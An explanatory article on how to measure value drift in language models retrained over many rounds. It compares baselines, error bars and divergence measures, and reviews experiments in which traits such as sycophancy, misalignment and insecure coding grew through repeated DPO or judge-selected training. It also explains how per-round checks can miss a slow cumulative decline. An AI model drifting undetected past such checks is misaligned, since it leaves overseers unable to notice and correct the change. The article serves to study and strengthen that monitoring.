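# Choosing the baseline for measuring value drift in iterative post-training

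## Three reference points for judging a retrained model

Iterative post-training means repeatedly retraining a language model after its initial training on general text. In each round, developers collect the model's answers to a set of prompts, select or rank some of them, train the model on the selection and save the result. The saved model then writes the answers for the next round. Developers do this to make the model more useful, but it can also change how often the model flatters people, refuses requests or takes sides on political questions. Value drift is a common name for such changes.

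Anyone checking for drift can compare the new model with the version from just before the latest round, the version from before the first round, or a written description of how the model should behave. The choice matters because a model can pass the first comparison after every round and still fail the other two.

### How a round works

After pretraining, the first phase of training, a model is mainly good at continuing text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows such a model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with treaty dates and fragments of web pages. A post-trained model answers in two sentences.

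Two training methods matter most here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation uses a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, and trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used version that learns from these pairs without first training a separate model to score answers.

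*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an industrial example with six rounds. For each prompt, the developers typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers, usually from the previous round's best checkpoint (saved model). A reward model, a separate model trained on human preference judgements, picked the best answer. The developers used these picks together with other data for SFT, then ran DPO on recent human comparisons. In other designs, the model judges its own answers. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), each later model comes from training its predecessor on preference pairs that the predecessor wrote and judged.

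$M_0$ is the original model and $M_k$ is the checkpoint after round $k$. Each round can continue training from $M_{k-1}$ or restart from an earlier checkpoint. Bai, Bai, Fan and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with the computer-operating agent in *Qwen-CUA*, refreshing the training data between iterations and starting every SFT run from the same earlier checkpoint. They say they did this to pass improvements on through the data and avoid inheriting "optimization drift" through the weights. Comparing $M_{k-1}$ with $M_k$ is still useful in such a loop, but the difference reflects two whole training runs from a common start rather than one additional round of training.

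### Value scores and drift

A value score measures how often or how strongly a model's answers to a set of prompts express some value. Suppose an evaluation has 640 prompts in which users show the model mediocre work and ask for its opinion. A person or another model marks each answer as flattering or not. If 256 answers are flattering, the model's score is 40%.

Published scores are often about this simple. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two demographic groups give different majority answers. They counted how often the model's answer matched each group's and reported one group's share of those matches. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used 550 prompts on 11 topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Their "drift magnitude"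 is the difference in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints.

Drift is again a neutral term here, meaning any change in the value score, whether or not it is wanted. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on a set of real chat conversations, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Some developers would welcome that change and others would call it evasive, and the score can't be used to decide between those views.

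A model's score also depends on the settings used in the test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model turned down resources and powers it did not need. With step-by-step reasoning on, it gave the aligned answer about 1 percentage point less often than a version fine-tuned only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires the same prompts, grader and settings for both, because otherwise the difference in scores may have nothing to do with training.

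### The three baselines

Comparing $M_k$ with the previous checkpoint shows what the latest round changed. The difference is the step:

$$d_k = s(M_k) - s(M_{k-1})$$

where $s$ is the value score. This is the comparison to reach for when something goes wrong and the developers need to know which batch of data to inspect. Release documents often use a similar baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model to compare against, since there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

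Comparing $M_k$ with the original model shows how far the model has come. The difference is the displacement:

$$D_k = s(M_k) - s(M_0) = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k$$

The anchor model is a fixed earlier model, usually $M_0$, though developers can choose another. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait, trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs, and measured every later cycle against the model that first received the trait.

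The third comparison uses a specification, a written statement of how the model should behave, rather than an earlier model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". To measure how well a model follows it, OpenAI wrote 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the document, each with a short rubric explaining what compliance means. The score shows whether the model behaves as it should on the points the prompts cover.

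The three reference points can lead to different judgments, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer starts with a model that flatters on 40% of the 640 prompts. The specification forbids flattery, so compliance is the share of prompts without it, initially 60%. Each of ten rounds then lowers flattery by 2 percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Flattering answers | Step | Displacement | Compliance |
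|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | 40% | – | – | 60% |
| $M_1$ | 38% | −2 | −2 | 62% |
| $M_5$ | 30% | −2 | −10 | 70% |
| $M_{10}$ | 20% | −2 | −20 | 80% |

Measured by steps, from each round to the next, the model barely changes. Measured by displacement from the original model, it changes a great deal, and a cautious team might halt training as a result. Measured against the specification, it clearly improves, though it still flatters one user in five and is far from finished. If flattery instead rose from 5% to 25%, the steps and the displacement would be the same size, but compliance with the specification would fall from 95% to 75%, so only the specification can be used to distinguish improvement from decline.

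None of these comparisons isolates the cause of a change. Liu and colleagues point out that when each training stage begins from the previous checkpoint, a single sequence cannot separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from earlier ones, so they trained models along five different paths. Kaplan addressed a related problem, that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, by using a control as his main baseline. This was the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

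The unmodified model refused 87% of harmful requests, the control 79%, and the model trained only on harmful advice 62%. The last model's refusal rate was therefore 25 points below the unmodified model's but only 16 below the control's. The difference between those two drops comes entirely from the choice of baseline, though both figures are rough because the test had only 35 questions.

### Noise, errors and tolerance

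The figures in the invented case are true rates, which nobody ever sees. A real evaluation uses a limited set of prompts, and a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Sampling error is the resulting gap between the measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give. The standard error is its typical size. For a yes-or-no score $s$ on $n$ independent prompts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

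$$SE = \sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

With a score of 40% on 640 prompts, that is 1.9 points. A difference between two models carries the error of both:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

For the step from 40% to 38% this comes to about 2.7 points, which is larger than the step itself.

An analyst can reduce the standard error with little extra effort by having both models answer the same prompts and taking the difference in scores on each prompt. Much of the variation between easy and hard prompts then cancels out. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever practical. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 2.7 to 1.9 points.

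The formulas above also assume that the prompts are independent, but 640 prompts made by wording each of 128 questions five ways are not. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

A test for change can report a change that didn't happen (a false alarm) or fail to report one that did (a missed change). Analysts usually accept a 5% false-alarm rate, which means reporting a change when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. This detection threshold is about 5.3 points in the unpaired example.

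Kaplan checked the false-alarm rate by running each of 40 model configurations twice on the same questions and comparing the two runs. They typically differed by about 3 points. The test reported a change in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

A test will miss a true change equal to the detection threshold, 5.3 points, about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to inflate it. The threshold is therefore not the smallest change that the test will reliably catch. To be caught 80% of the time, a change has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.6 points here. Kaplan reports this larger figure as the "minimum detectable drift". Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many independent questions, or 2,560 prompts in this example.

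The tolerance is the largest difference from the baseline that a check accepts. It should come from a judgement about how much change would matter. Statistics can show whether the evaluation is precise enough to enforce the tolerance, but not what the tolerance should be.

Suppose the tolerance is 3 points in either direction and the first round produces a measured step of −2. That step is inside the tolerance and well below the detection threshold, but the 90% confidence interval, a range of true values compatible with the measurement, runs from about −6.5 to +2.5, so the true step could be twice the tolerance. The result therefore supports "no change detected" but not "change within tolerance", which needs much more data. Ten such rounds can also add up to a large displacement if the steps are in the same direction, even though no single round shows a significant change.

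### The reference model in training is something else

The word "reference" has a second use in post-training, which causes confusion. Many training methods, including DPO, keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference model, and penalise the new model for moving too far from it. This limits how much the new model's probabilities for whole answers can change during training. A measurement baseline is used only after training, when someone compares value scores. The reference model and the baseline can be the same model, but they don't have to be.

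In iterative work they often differ. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports that when the developer names no reference, one common software setup copies the model as it stands at the start of the DPO run. Over ten rounds, each starting from the previous round's checkpoint, the reference moves nine times, from $M_0$ to $M_9$, without anyone deciding that it should. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) presents the moving reference as typical in iterative DPO and warns that errors learned in one round then pass into the next round's training objective.

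There are still reasons to update the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a comparison in which an updated reference gave better results than a fixed one. Some preference methods use no reference model at all.

Earlier models can fill several roles at once, as in the DPO experiments of Roe and colleagues. In their main setup, the previous checkpoint was the training reference and also wrote the preferred answers, while the initial model wrote the rejected ones. The baseline for measurement was the model that had first received the trait. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) trains a model to write questions about images. In every round, the latest model proposes new questions, and $M_0$ rewrites and filters them.

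So readers learn little from a statement that training "kept the model close to the reference" unless they know which model was the reference. If it was $M_{k-1}$, the penalty restrained the change in each round but not the total distance from $M_0$. Even with a fixed reference, the value score can shift, because the penalty applies to the probabilities of answers in general, and a modest change in those probabilities can still turn a frank opinion into a flattering one.

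## How changes too small to detect in one round add up

A change of 1 percentage point in a value score in one round is hard to detect and, on its own, rarely worth acting on. After twenty rounds with changes of that size, the score may have moved by 20 points, by 4 or 5, or not at all. The total depends on how the changes are correlated across rounds, which can't be determined from a single round.

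### Three ways for steps to combine

When each round changes a model by the same amount in the same direction, the total drift grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If a model starts at 85% compliance with its specification and loses one percentage point per round, it will be at 65% after twenty rounds. This is likely when something in the training loop pushes the model the same way each time, for example when the same reward model selects the training data every round and scores flattering answers slightly higher.

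If each step is equally likely to go up or down, regardless of the previous steps, the steps partly cancel. The variances of independent steps add, so if each step has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the total change after $N$ rounds has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{N}$ points. For twenty rounds with $\sigma = 1$, that is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 points. About one in twenty such series ends up 9 points or more from where it started, even with no systematic tendency in either direction.

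Steps can also cancel out completely. For example, one round might make the model refuse more often, users complain, and the next round's data makes it refuse less. Twenty steps that alternate between +1 and −1 leave the score where it began.

A real series may well be a mixture. If the steps average $\mu$ and vary independently around that average with standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $N$ rounds

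$$\text{average displacement} = N\mu, \qquad \text{typical scatter} = \sigma\sqrt{N}$$

Over many rounds, the average change accumulates faster than scatter does, so even a small average change eventually exceeds the scatter. If the average step is −0.25 points with a scatter of 1 point, about 40% of individual steps go up, and the first few rounds look random. By round 16 the accumulated drop and the scatter are both 4 points, and by round 100 they are 25 and 10 points. Scatter also grows faster when successive steps resemble each other. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.5 that fades over longer gaps, the typical displacement after twenty 1-point steps is about 7.5 points instead of 4.5.

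Averaging across different values can also hide changes. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of alignment, Kaplan found clear shifts in two while the overall score stayed the same. Each value therefore needs its own running total.

### Ten rounds of 1 point each

Suppose a model complies with its specification on 85% of 640 independent prompts, giving one answer to each. The formulas from the previous section give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/640}$, about 1.4 points, for one model and 2.0 points for the difference between two. The measured gap is statistically significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level only if it is at least 3.9 points.

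Now let true compliance fall by exactly 1 point in each of ten rounds, from 85% to 75%. The measured step in any one round is centred on −1, half a standard error below zero. The chance that it crosses the threshold in either direction is

$$\Phi(-1.96 + 0.5) + \Phi(-1.96 - 0.5) \approx 0.072 + 0.007 \approx 8\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An unchanged model would set off the same test 5% of the time. The few alarms that do occur are also misleading. Each one reports a step of at least 3.9 points, nearly four times the true size, and about one in eleven points the wrong way, towards better compliance.

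By round ten the displacement is 10 points, or about five standard errors, and a direct comparison with $M_0$ detects it over 99% of the time. The table compares the two methods across the series. It uses a standard error of 2 points throughout, although the actual value rises to about 2.2 as compliance falls. It also assumes that the evaluator draws new samples from both models for every step test, so that the tests are independent.

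| Round | True displacement | One test against $M_0$ detects it | At least one step alarm so far | Same, if the model never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | −2 | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 4 | −4 | 52% | 28% | 19% |
| 6 | −6 | 85% | 39% | 26% |
| 8 | −8 | 98% | 48% | 34% |
| 10 | −10 | over 99% | 56% | 40% |

Ten step tests raise at least one alarm 56% of the time under this drift and 40% of the time under none, so an alarm is weak evidence. Someone who began by thinking drift and no drift equally likely should move only to 58% in favour of drift after seeing one. After an alarm from a single planned comparison with $M_0$ at round ten, the same person should move to about 95%. (A team that tests against $M_0$ after every round also collects extra false alarms, and needs a correction for repeated testing.)

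In 44% of such series, no step test detects a change, so a rule that accepts each checkpoint unless it is detectably worse than the last would let the whole 10-point decline through. Statisticians who work on clinical trials call this kind of decline bio-creep.

### The price of a more sensitive test

The obvious remedy is a bigger evaluation. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a chosen difference. For yes-or-no scores, with one answer per prompt and a separate set of prompts for each model, it reduces to

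$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\left[s_A(1-s_A) + s_B(1-s_B)\right]}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts per model, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The constants $z_{\alpha/2}$ and $z_\beta$ set the false-alarm rate and the chance of a missed change. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection they are 1.96 and 0.84.

With both scores near 85%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 prompts per model. Because $\delta$ is squared, a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many:

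| Difference to detect | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 800 |
| 1 point | 20,000 |
| 0.5 points | 80,000 |

Detecting the 1-point steps in the example would therefore take 20,000 prompts per model in every round, while a few hundred are enough to detect the 10-point displacement at the end. Ordinary benchmarks have far fewer than 20,000 prompts. The paper *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within sampling noise.

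Kaplan calculates that raising the chance of detection from 80% to 90% increases the smallest detectable change by a factor of 1.16 if the questions stay the same. Keeping the smallest detectable change fixed instead takes about a third more questions. He suggests aiming for 90% when missing an unsafe model would be the worse error.

There are cheaper ways to gain precision, though none closes the gap. The full version of Miller's formula replaces the square bracket with

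$$\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}$$

The first term is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models when both answer the same prompts. The other two come from randomness in the answers, and they shrink as $K$, the number of answers each model gives per prompt, increases. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With unlimited answers, it would still be about 6.6 points, because the variation between prompts remains.

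Paired comparison should be especially useful for neighbouring checkpoints, whose answers tend to be similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the paired variance could fall to zero if the two models' scores were perfectly correlated. Random variation in the answers usually prevents that. In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of detecting a 1-point step from 8% to 11%, and a correlation of 0.9 raises it to 35%.

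Improving the grader would probably help less than adding questions. Kaplan found that his grader accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in his comparisons, and that most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. He concludes that money is better spent on more questions.

The number of replies needed also depends on the score, since $s(1-s)$ is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. By Kaplan's calculation, telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model, a twentieth of the number needed to detect the same half-point difference at 85%. Using rewordings of the same question increases the number needed, because their results are correlated. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

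Scores close to 100% have a drawback too. Kaplan's 30 self-interest questions could detect a drift of about 3 points in a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, compared with roughly 6.5 to 11 points in models that started lower. But when a second grader rated the answers from 1 to 7, 97% of the answers from the version fine-tuned on correct advice scored 7. When nearly every answer gets the top score, the scores vary little partly because the scale has little room to register a change.

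### Adding up stored scores

A team that can't afford 20,000 prompts a round may already have what it needs to see the displacement. Suppose it evaluates each checkpoint once, stores the measured score $m_k$, and computes each step from the stored numbers. Then

$$(m_1 - m_0) + (m_2 - m_1) + \dots + (m_{10} - m_9) = m_{10} - m_0$$

When the ten measured steps are added together, every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, along with its sampling error. If $M_3$ scores too low by chance, step 3 comes out too low and step 4 too high by the same amount. The sum therefore equals the measured displacement exactly, and its standard error is 2 points, the same as for the direct comparison.

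With stored scores, choosing $M_{k-1}$ or $M_0$ as the baseline changes the decision rule but not the data. The step rule applies the 3.9-point threshold to each of the ten differences between neighbouring scores, while the displacement rule applies it to the difference between the first and last scores. A team could pass all ten step tests even though its stored scores fell by 10 points overall. Sharing scores also makes the step tests dependent, because an error in one score can affect two steps. False alarms then tend to come in pairs, and the chance of at least one in ten rounds is a little below 40%.

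The errors no longer cancel if the team evaluates both models again in every round, with new prompts or new answers, and keeps only the differences. $M_3$ then gets one score as the new model and another as the old one. Ten independent errors of 2 points each give the sum a standard error of $2\sqrt{10}$, or 6.3 points. The summed steps would have to reach 12.4 points to count as a detected change, so the true fall of 10 points would be detected only about 35% of the time. The team can fix this by running $M_0$ and $M_{10}$ once more and comparing them directly.

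Stored scores can be compared with new ones only if the evaluation has stayed the same. Kaplan found that scores for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is as much as three of the steps in the example. Re-running $M_0$ alongside the newest checkpoint guards against this and requires only one extra evaluation. A large gap between the old and new scores for $M_0$ is a sign that the evaluation has changed.

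### Which distances can be summed

A single score can miss changes that offset each other. Suppose a model supports a policy in 20% of its answers, opposes it in 20% and stays neutral in 60%. After a round of training, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Its average stance is the same, but it now takes sides in 60% of its answers instead of 40%. An evaluator can detect this change by measuring the distance between the two distributions of answers.

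Total variation distance is the simplest choice. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible outcomes $x$,

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

In the example, the total variation distance is half of 10 + 10 + 20, or 20 points. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, equivalently define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one set of outcomes. It runs from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no value score based on these outcomes is the probability of one such set, such as the flattering answers, so it cannot change by more than the total variation distance.

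Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh list among its properties the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour:

$$TV(M_0, M_2) \le TV(M_0, M_1) + TV(M_1, M_2)$$

Applying this repeatedly shows that if each of $N$ steps stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the last model is within $N\varepsilon$ of the first. This guarantee is sound but weak. Over twenty rounds, a tolerance of 3 points per round allows 60 points of drift, and a tolerance of 5 points allows 100, so the guarantee no longer excludes any amount of drift.

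The inequality applies to true distances, but measured distances also include noise, which cannot cancel when they are added because a distance is never negative. For a model that scores 85% on 640 prompts, the difference between two evaluations has a standard error of 2 points, so two evaluations of the same unchanged model will differ by 1.6 points on average. Adding up ten such distances would show about 16 points of movement even though the model had not changed.

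The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence behaves differently. It is the measure that many post-training methods use to penalise distance from the reference model:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the log ratio of their probability under $P$ to their probability under $Q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is not a true metric, as Gibbs and Su note, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the value and the triangle inequality fails.

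A simple case makes the failure visible. Suppose a grader rates how flattering each answer is, the ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises by 0.1 in every round. For two such distributions the KL divergence is half the square of the distance between their means, a special case of the general formula that Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, take as their starting point. Over twenty rounds:

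| Measure | Each round | Sum of 20 rounds | $M_0$ to $M_{20}$ directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| KL divergence | 0.005 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

The total variation distance from start to finish is less than the sum of the distances for each round, which it can never exceed. The KL divergence from start to finish is twenty times the sum of the divergences for each round, because KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. Over twenty rounds the shift becomes twenty times as large, so the divergence is four hundred times that of one round, whereas adding up the rounds gives only twenty times that of one round.

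Xiao and colleagues worked out how bad this can get for normal distributions in general. If two successive steps have small divergences $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the divergence from start to finish is at most about

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2} = \left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_2}\right)^2$$

Two small, equal steps can therefore leave the ends four times as far apart as one step would, rather than twice as far, as simple addition would suggest. An earlier result gave an upper bound of eight times, which researchers had already used to extend a safety guarantee for one step of reinforcement learning to several. The factor grows with the size of the steps, and two steps of size 1 can leave the ends 8.1 apart.

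Outside the normal family, even that limit doesn't hold. Suppose the rate of some harmful answer falls from 5% to 1% in one round and to one in a million in the next. The two steps have KL divergences of 0.04 and 0.08, but the divergence of the first model from the last is 0.49, and it grows without bound as the final rate approaches zero. KL divergence doesn't show that this change is an improvement, because it measures only how different two distributions are.

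A developer who uses a moving reference model and holds each round to a KL divergence of 0.005 from the previous checkpoint cannot add up twenty rounds and report a total of 0.1. Total variation distances can be added to bound the total, and Pinsker's inequality limits each one to at most $\sqrt{KL/2}$. That gives 0.05 per round and 1.0 over twenty rounds, which is the largest value possible, so the bound places no limit on the distance from $M_0$. To enforce a drift budget in KL divergence, the developer has to measure the divergence between $M_0$ and the current checkpoint.

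## Whether value changes accumulate in actual training

Few researchers have followed a value through enough rounds of training to find out whether small changes keep moving it in the same direction. Existing experiments suggest that this depends mostly on whether each round continues from the previous round's checkpoint and whether something in the training loop keeps favouring the value.

### Seven traits, retrained over many cycles

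Roe and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave each model one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, a superstitious optimism they call "lucky", and "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone. They then ran repeated cycles of training, each on the previous model's outputs. After every cycle, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to 12 prompts per trait from 1 to 100.

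A run counted as amplification if its score in any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the score of the model that first received the trait, even if the rise didn't last. Roe and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points to exceed the noise between runs.

The experiments began with SFT on the predecessor's chat answers. Every cycle restarted from the initial model, so traits could carry over only through the data. Amplification was rare and depended on small details. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the lucky trait from 24 examples, the trait grew in runs with 30 or 40 new answers per cycle. When the model learned it from 26 examples, the trait had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. With larger datasets, traits stayed steady, in some runs for 20 cycles, but did not grow.

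Reruns of the amplified cases showed that amplification depended heavily on chance. With the same starting model and new random seeds, 43 of 170 reruns amplified the trait again. When the researchers also retrained the starting model, only 1 of 170 did. That last figure probably exaggerates how fragile amplification is, because for some traits the starting examples were so close to the minimum needed that many retrained models never acquired the trait and so had nothing to amplify.

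In another set of runs, the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, to simulate model-written text entering pretraining data. Of these 270 trials, 12 (about 4%) showed amplification.

These results are reassuring about runaway growth but much less informative about slow drift. A steady gain of 1 point per cycle for ten cycles would count as no amplification under the 15-point rule. The rule also detects only increases. In many runs the trait decayed towards the initial model's level, which is welcome if the trait is sycophancy but would be the kind of drift developers worry about if the trait were refusing harmful requests.

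### Why continued DPO amplified traits

The results were different with DPO. Each cycle continued training the same small Qwen model from the last checkpoint, using 40 to 160 preference pairs in which that checkpoint's answers were preferred to the initial model's. Bliss and lucky rose strongly, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. Amplification appeared across a wide range of settings.

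The DPO formula helps to explain this. At the start of a cycle, the model in training and its reference model are the same checkpoint, $\pi$. On average, the first update changes the model's weights in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here $y^+$ is a preferred answer, $y^-$ is a rejected one, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how close the model must stay to its reference. $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the change in the weights that makes answer $y$ more probable.

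If the model wrote the preferred answers itself, the first term averages to zero. Making some of its typical answers more probable makes others less probable, and over many samples the pushes cancel. What remains is the second term, which lowers the probability of the initial model's answers. Mathematically, this is a step towards a larger $KL(M_0\,\|\,\pi)$, so the loop rewards distance from the first model in a quite literal sense. (The result is exact only for the first update and for answers sampled at the model's own probabilities. The experiment used slightly less random sampling.)

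The trait also grew reliably in a variant where the checkpoint from two rounds earlier, rather than the initial model, wrote the rejected answers. Roe and colleagues expect amplification whenever the writer of the rejected answers shows less of the trait than the writer of the preferred ones, even if the difference is too small to appear in the score. Scores stayed very close to the initial model's in the early cycles before they climbed, so a check against either the initial model or the checkpoint from two rounds earlier would have found little at that point.

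Restarting every cycle from the initial model nearly removed the effect. The same formula suggests that this is because $M_0$, now the model in training, also wrote the rejected answers. The second term therefore averages to zero, while the first pulls the model towards its predecessor's answers. Each cycle then amounts to copying the previous one, which tends to lose a little of the value change. Amplification appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in every cycle, and even then the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

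Each cycle used its starting model as the training reference, so restarting changed both the starting weights and the reference. The experiment therefore cannot show which mattered more. A run that continued from the last checkpoint but kept $M_0$ as its reference would separate their effects.

Continued SFT did not reproduce the growth. SFT has no rejected answers to move away from, and training a model on an unselected sample of its own answers produces an average update of zero. In the hopelessness runs, continuing from the last checkpoint gave the same mixture of growth and collapse as restarting. A continued run with documents showed no significant amplification.

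Where traits did grow, the model's writing usually got worse. The lucky SFT model ended up producing almost nothing but emojis. Coherence scores fell much less under continued DPO, but in the example Roe and colleagues examined most closely, the average sentence was far shorter by the fourth cycle. Sentence length is therefore an easy extra measurement for a team running this kind of loop.

The experiments were small. The SFT runs used models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the reported DPO runs used only one model, with 4 billion parameters. The starting examples were extreme, every prompt was a single turn, and the loops did not mix in the varied data that a commercial pipeline would use. The scores are also noisy because they rely on twelve prompts and one grader. The mechanism is more likely than the particular rates to carry over to large models.

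### When a judge chooses the training data

The SFT loops above trained on the previous model's unfiltered outputs. Industrial pipelines usually select the best answers before training, and that selection can change a value even without preference pairs.

An independent researcher tested whether value changes accumulate in a five-week project in 2026, using one model with 4 billion parameters and another with 7 billion. The researcher first fine-tuned each model to tend either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In every round, the model wrote six candidate answers to each prompt. A judge model compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, and the model then trained on those. The value score for gambling was the share of the model's answers that chose the risky option on separate test prompts.

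The value moved to roughly the average of the answers the judge kept. If those answers chose the gamble 70% of the time, the best simple forecast for the next checkpoint was 70%. Over 340 rounds, this rule had an average error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change.

Two measurements predict what the judge will keep. Spread describes how widely the value scores vary among the six answers to a prompt, expressed as a standard deviation. Agreement describes how closely the judge's preferences track the value, expressed as a correlation. Approximately,

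$$\text{change in one round} = \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}$$

The formula resembles one that animal breeders use to predict the effect of selective breeding. The effect also depends on the number of candidates. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the top two of six gives a multiplier of about 0.95, which is close enough to 1 that the simple product works here. Keeping only the best of 10 would give about 1.5, and the best of 30 about 2.0. The Llama 3 developers sampled in that range, so a judge with the same slight bias could move a value further per round in a loop like theirs.

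Even a very slight bias in the judge is enough to make value changes accumulate. Suppose 40% of the candidates for every prompt are flattering, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49. If the judge's preferences had a correlation of just 0.02 with flattery, one round would raise the share of flattering responses by about 1 percentage point. Nobody would notice this bias by reading the judge's choices, and it would keep increasing flattery each round for as long as the correlation held.

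Measurements from the first round also predicted where a run would end. The researcher held those measurements fixed, applied the rule repeatedly, and forecast the final value with an average error of 0.118. Assuming no change gave an average error of 0.431, so the average run ended 43 points from where it began.

Most of that movement came early. The average run was 31 points from its start after one round and 43 after four. A loop can slow down because its candidates become alike, which leaves the judge less to choose between. In one stalled run, the researcher added answers from the base model (the model before post-training) to the candidates, and the value started moving again.

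A team that compares only neighbouring checkpoints in the later rounds of such a loop will measure small changes and may conclude that the model is stable. Its values are stable for the moment, but they are far from those of $M_0$, and a new source of data could change them again.

The forecasts were less reliable when the judge's agreement changed during a run. In one group of runs that differed only in random seed, some values rose and others fell. The project covered just two values, one of them measured through three questions about the model's own coding habits, so its error figures are only a starting point for other loops.

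### How far ordinary training stages move values

Two other projects tracked models' values across successive stages of post-training. Neither repeated the same round many times, but their results show how much a single stage can change values and whether later stages reverse those changes.

Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT changed values the most, and did so quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on real chats, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration had nearly peaked after 9% of the training steps. Models shifted toward the stance that was most common in their training data. About 72% of the relevant chat examples were neutral, and models trained on them became more neutral. In Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, 67% of the relevant examples supported the position in question, and training on it made the same Llama model more supportive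 on immigration.

They then applied three preference methods to the fine-tuned models. Besides DPO, they used PPO, which trains against a reward model while penalising distance from a fixed reference, and SimPO, which uses preference pairs without a reference model. On a standard preference dataset, the probability of a neutral stance changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
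|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That description is hard to justify if the purpose is to control drift, since all of the changes exceed a tolerance of 3 points and most exceed 10. They are also all shifts towards taking sides, the opposite of the shift that SFT on the chat data had produced.

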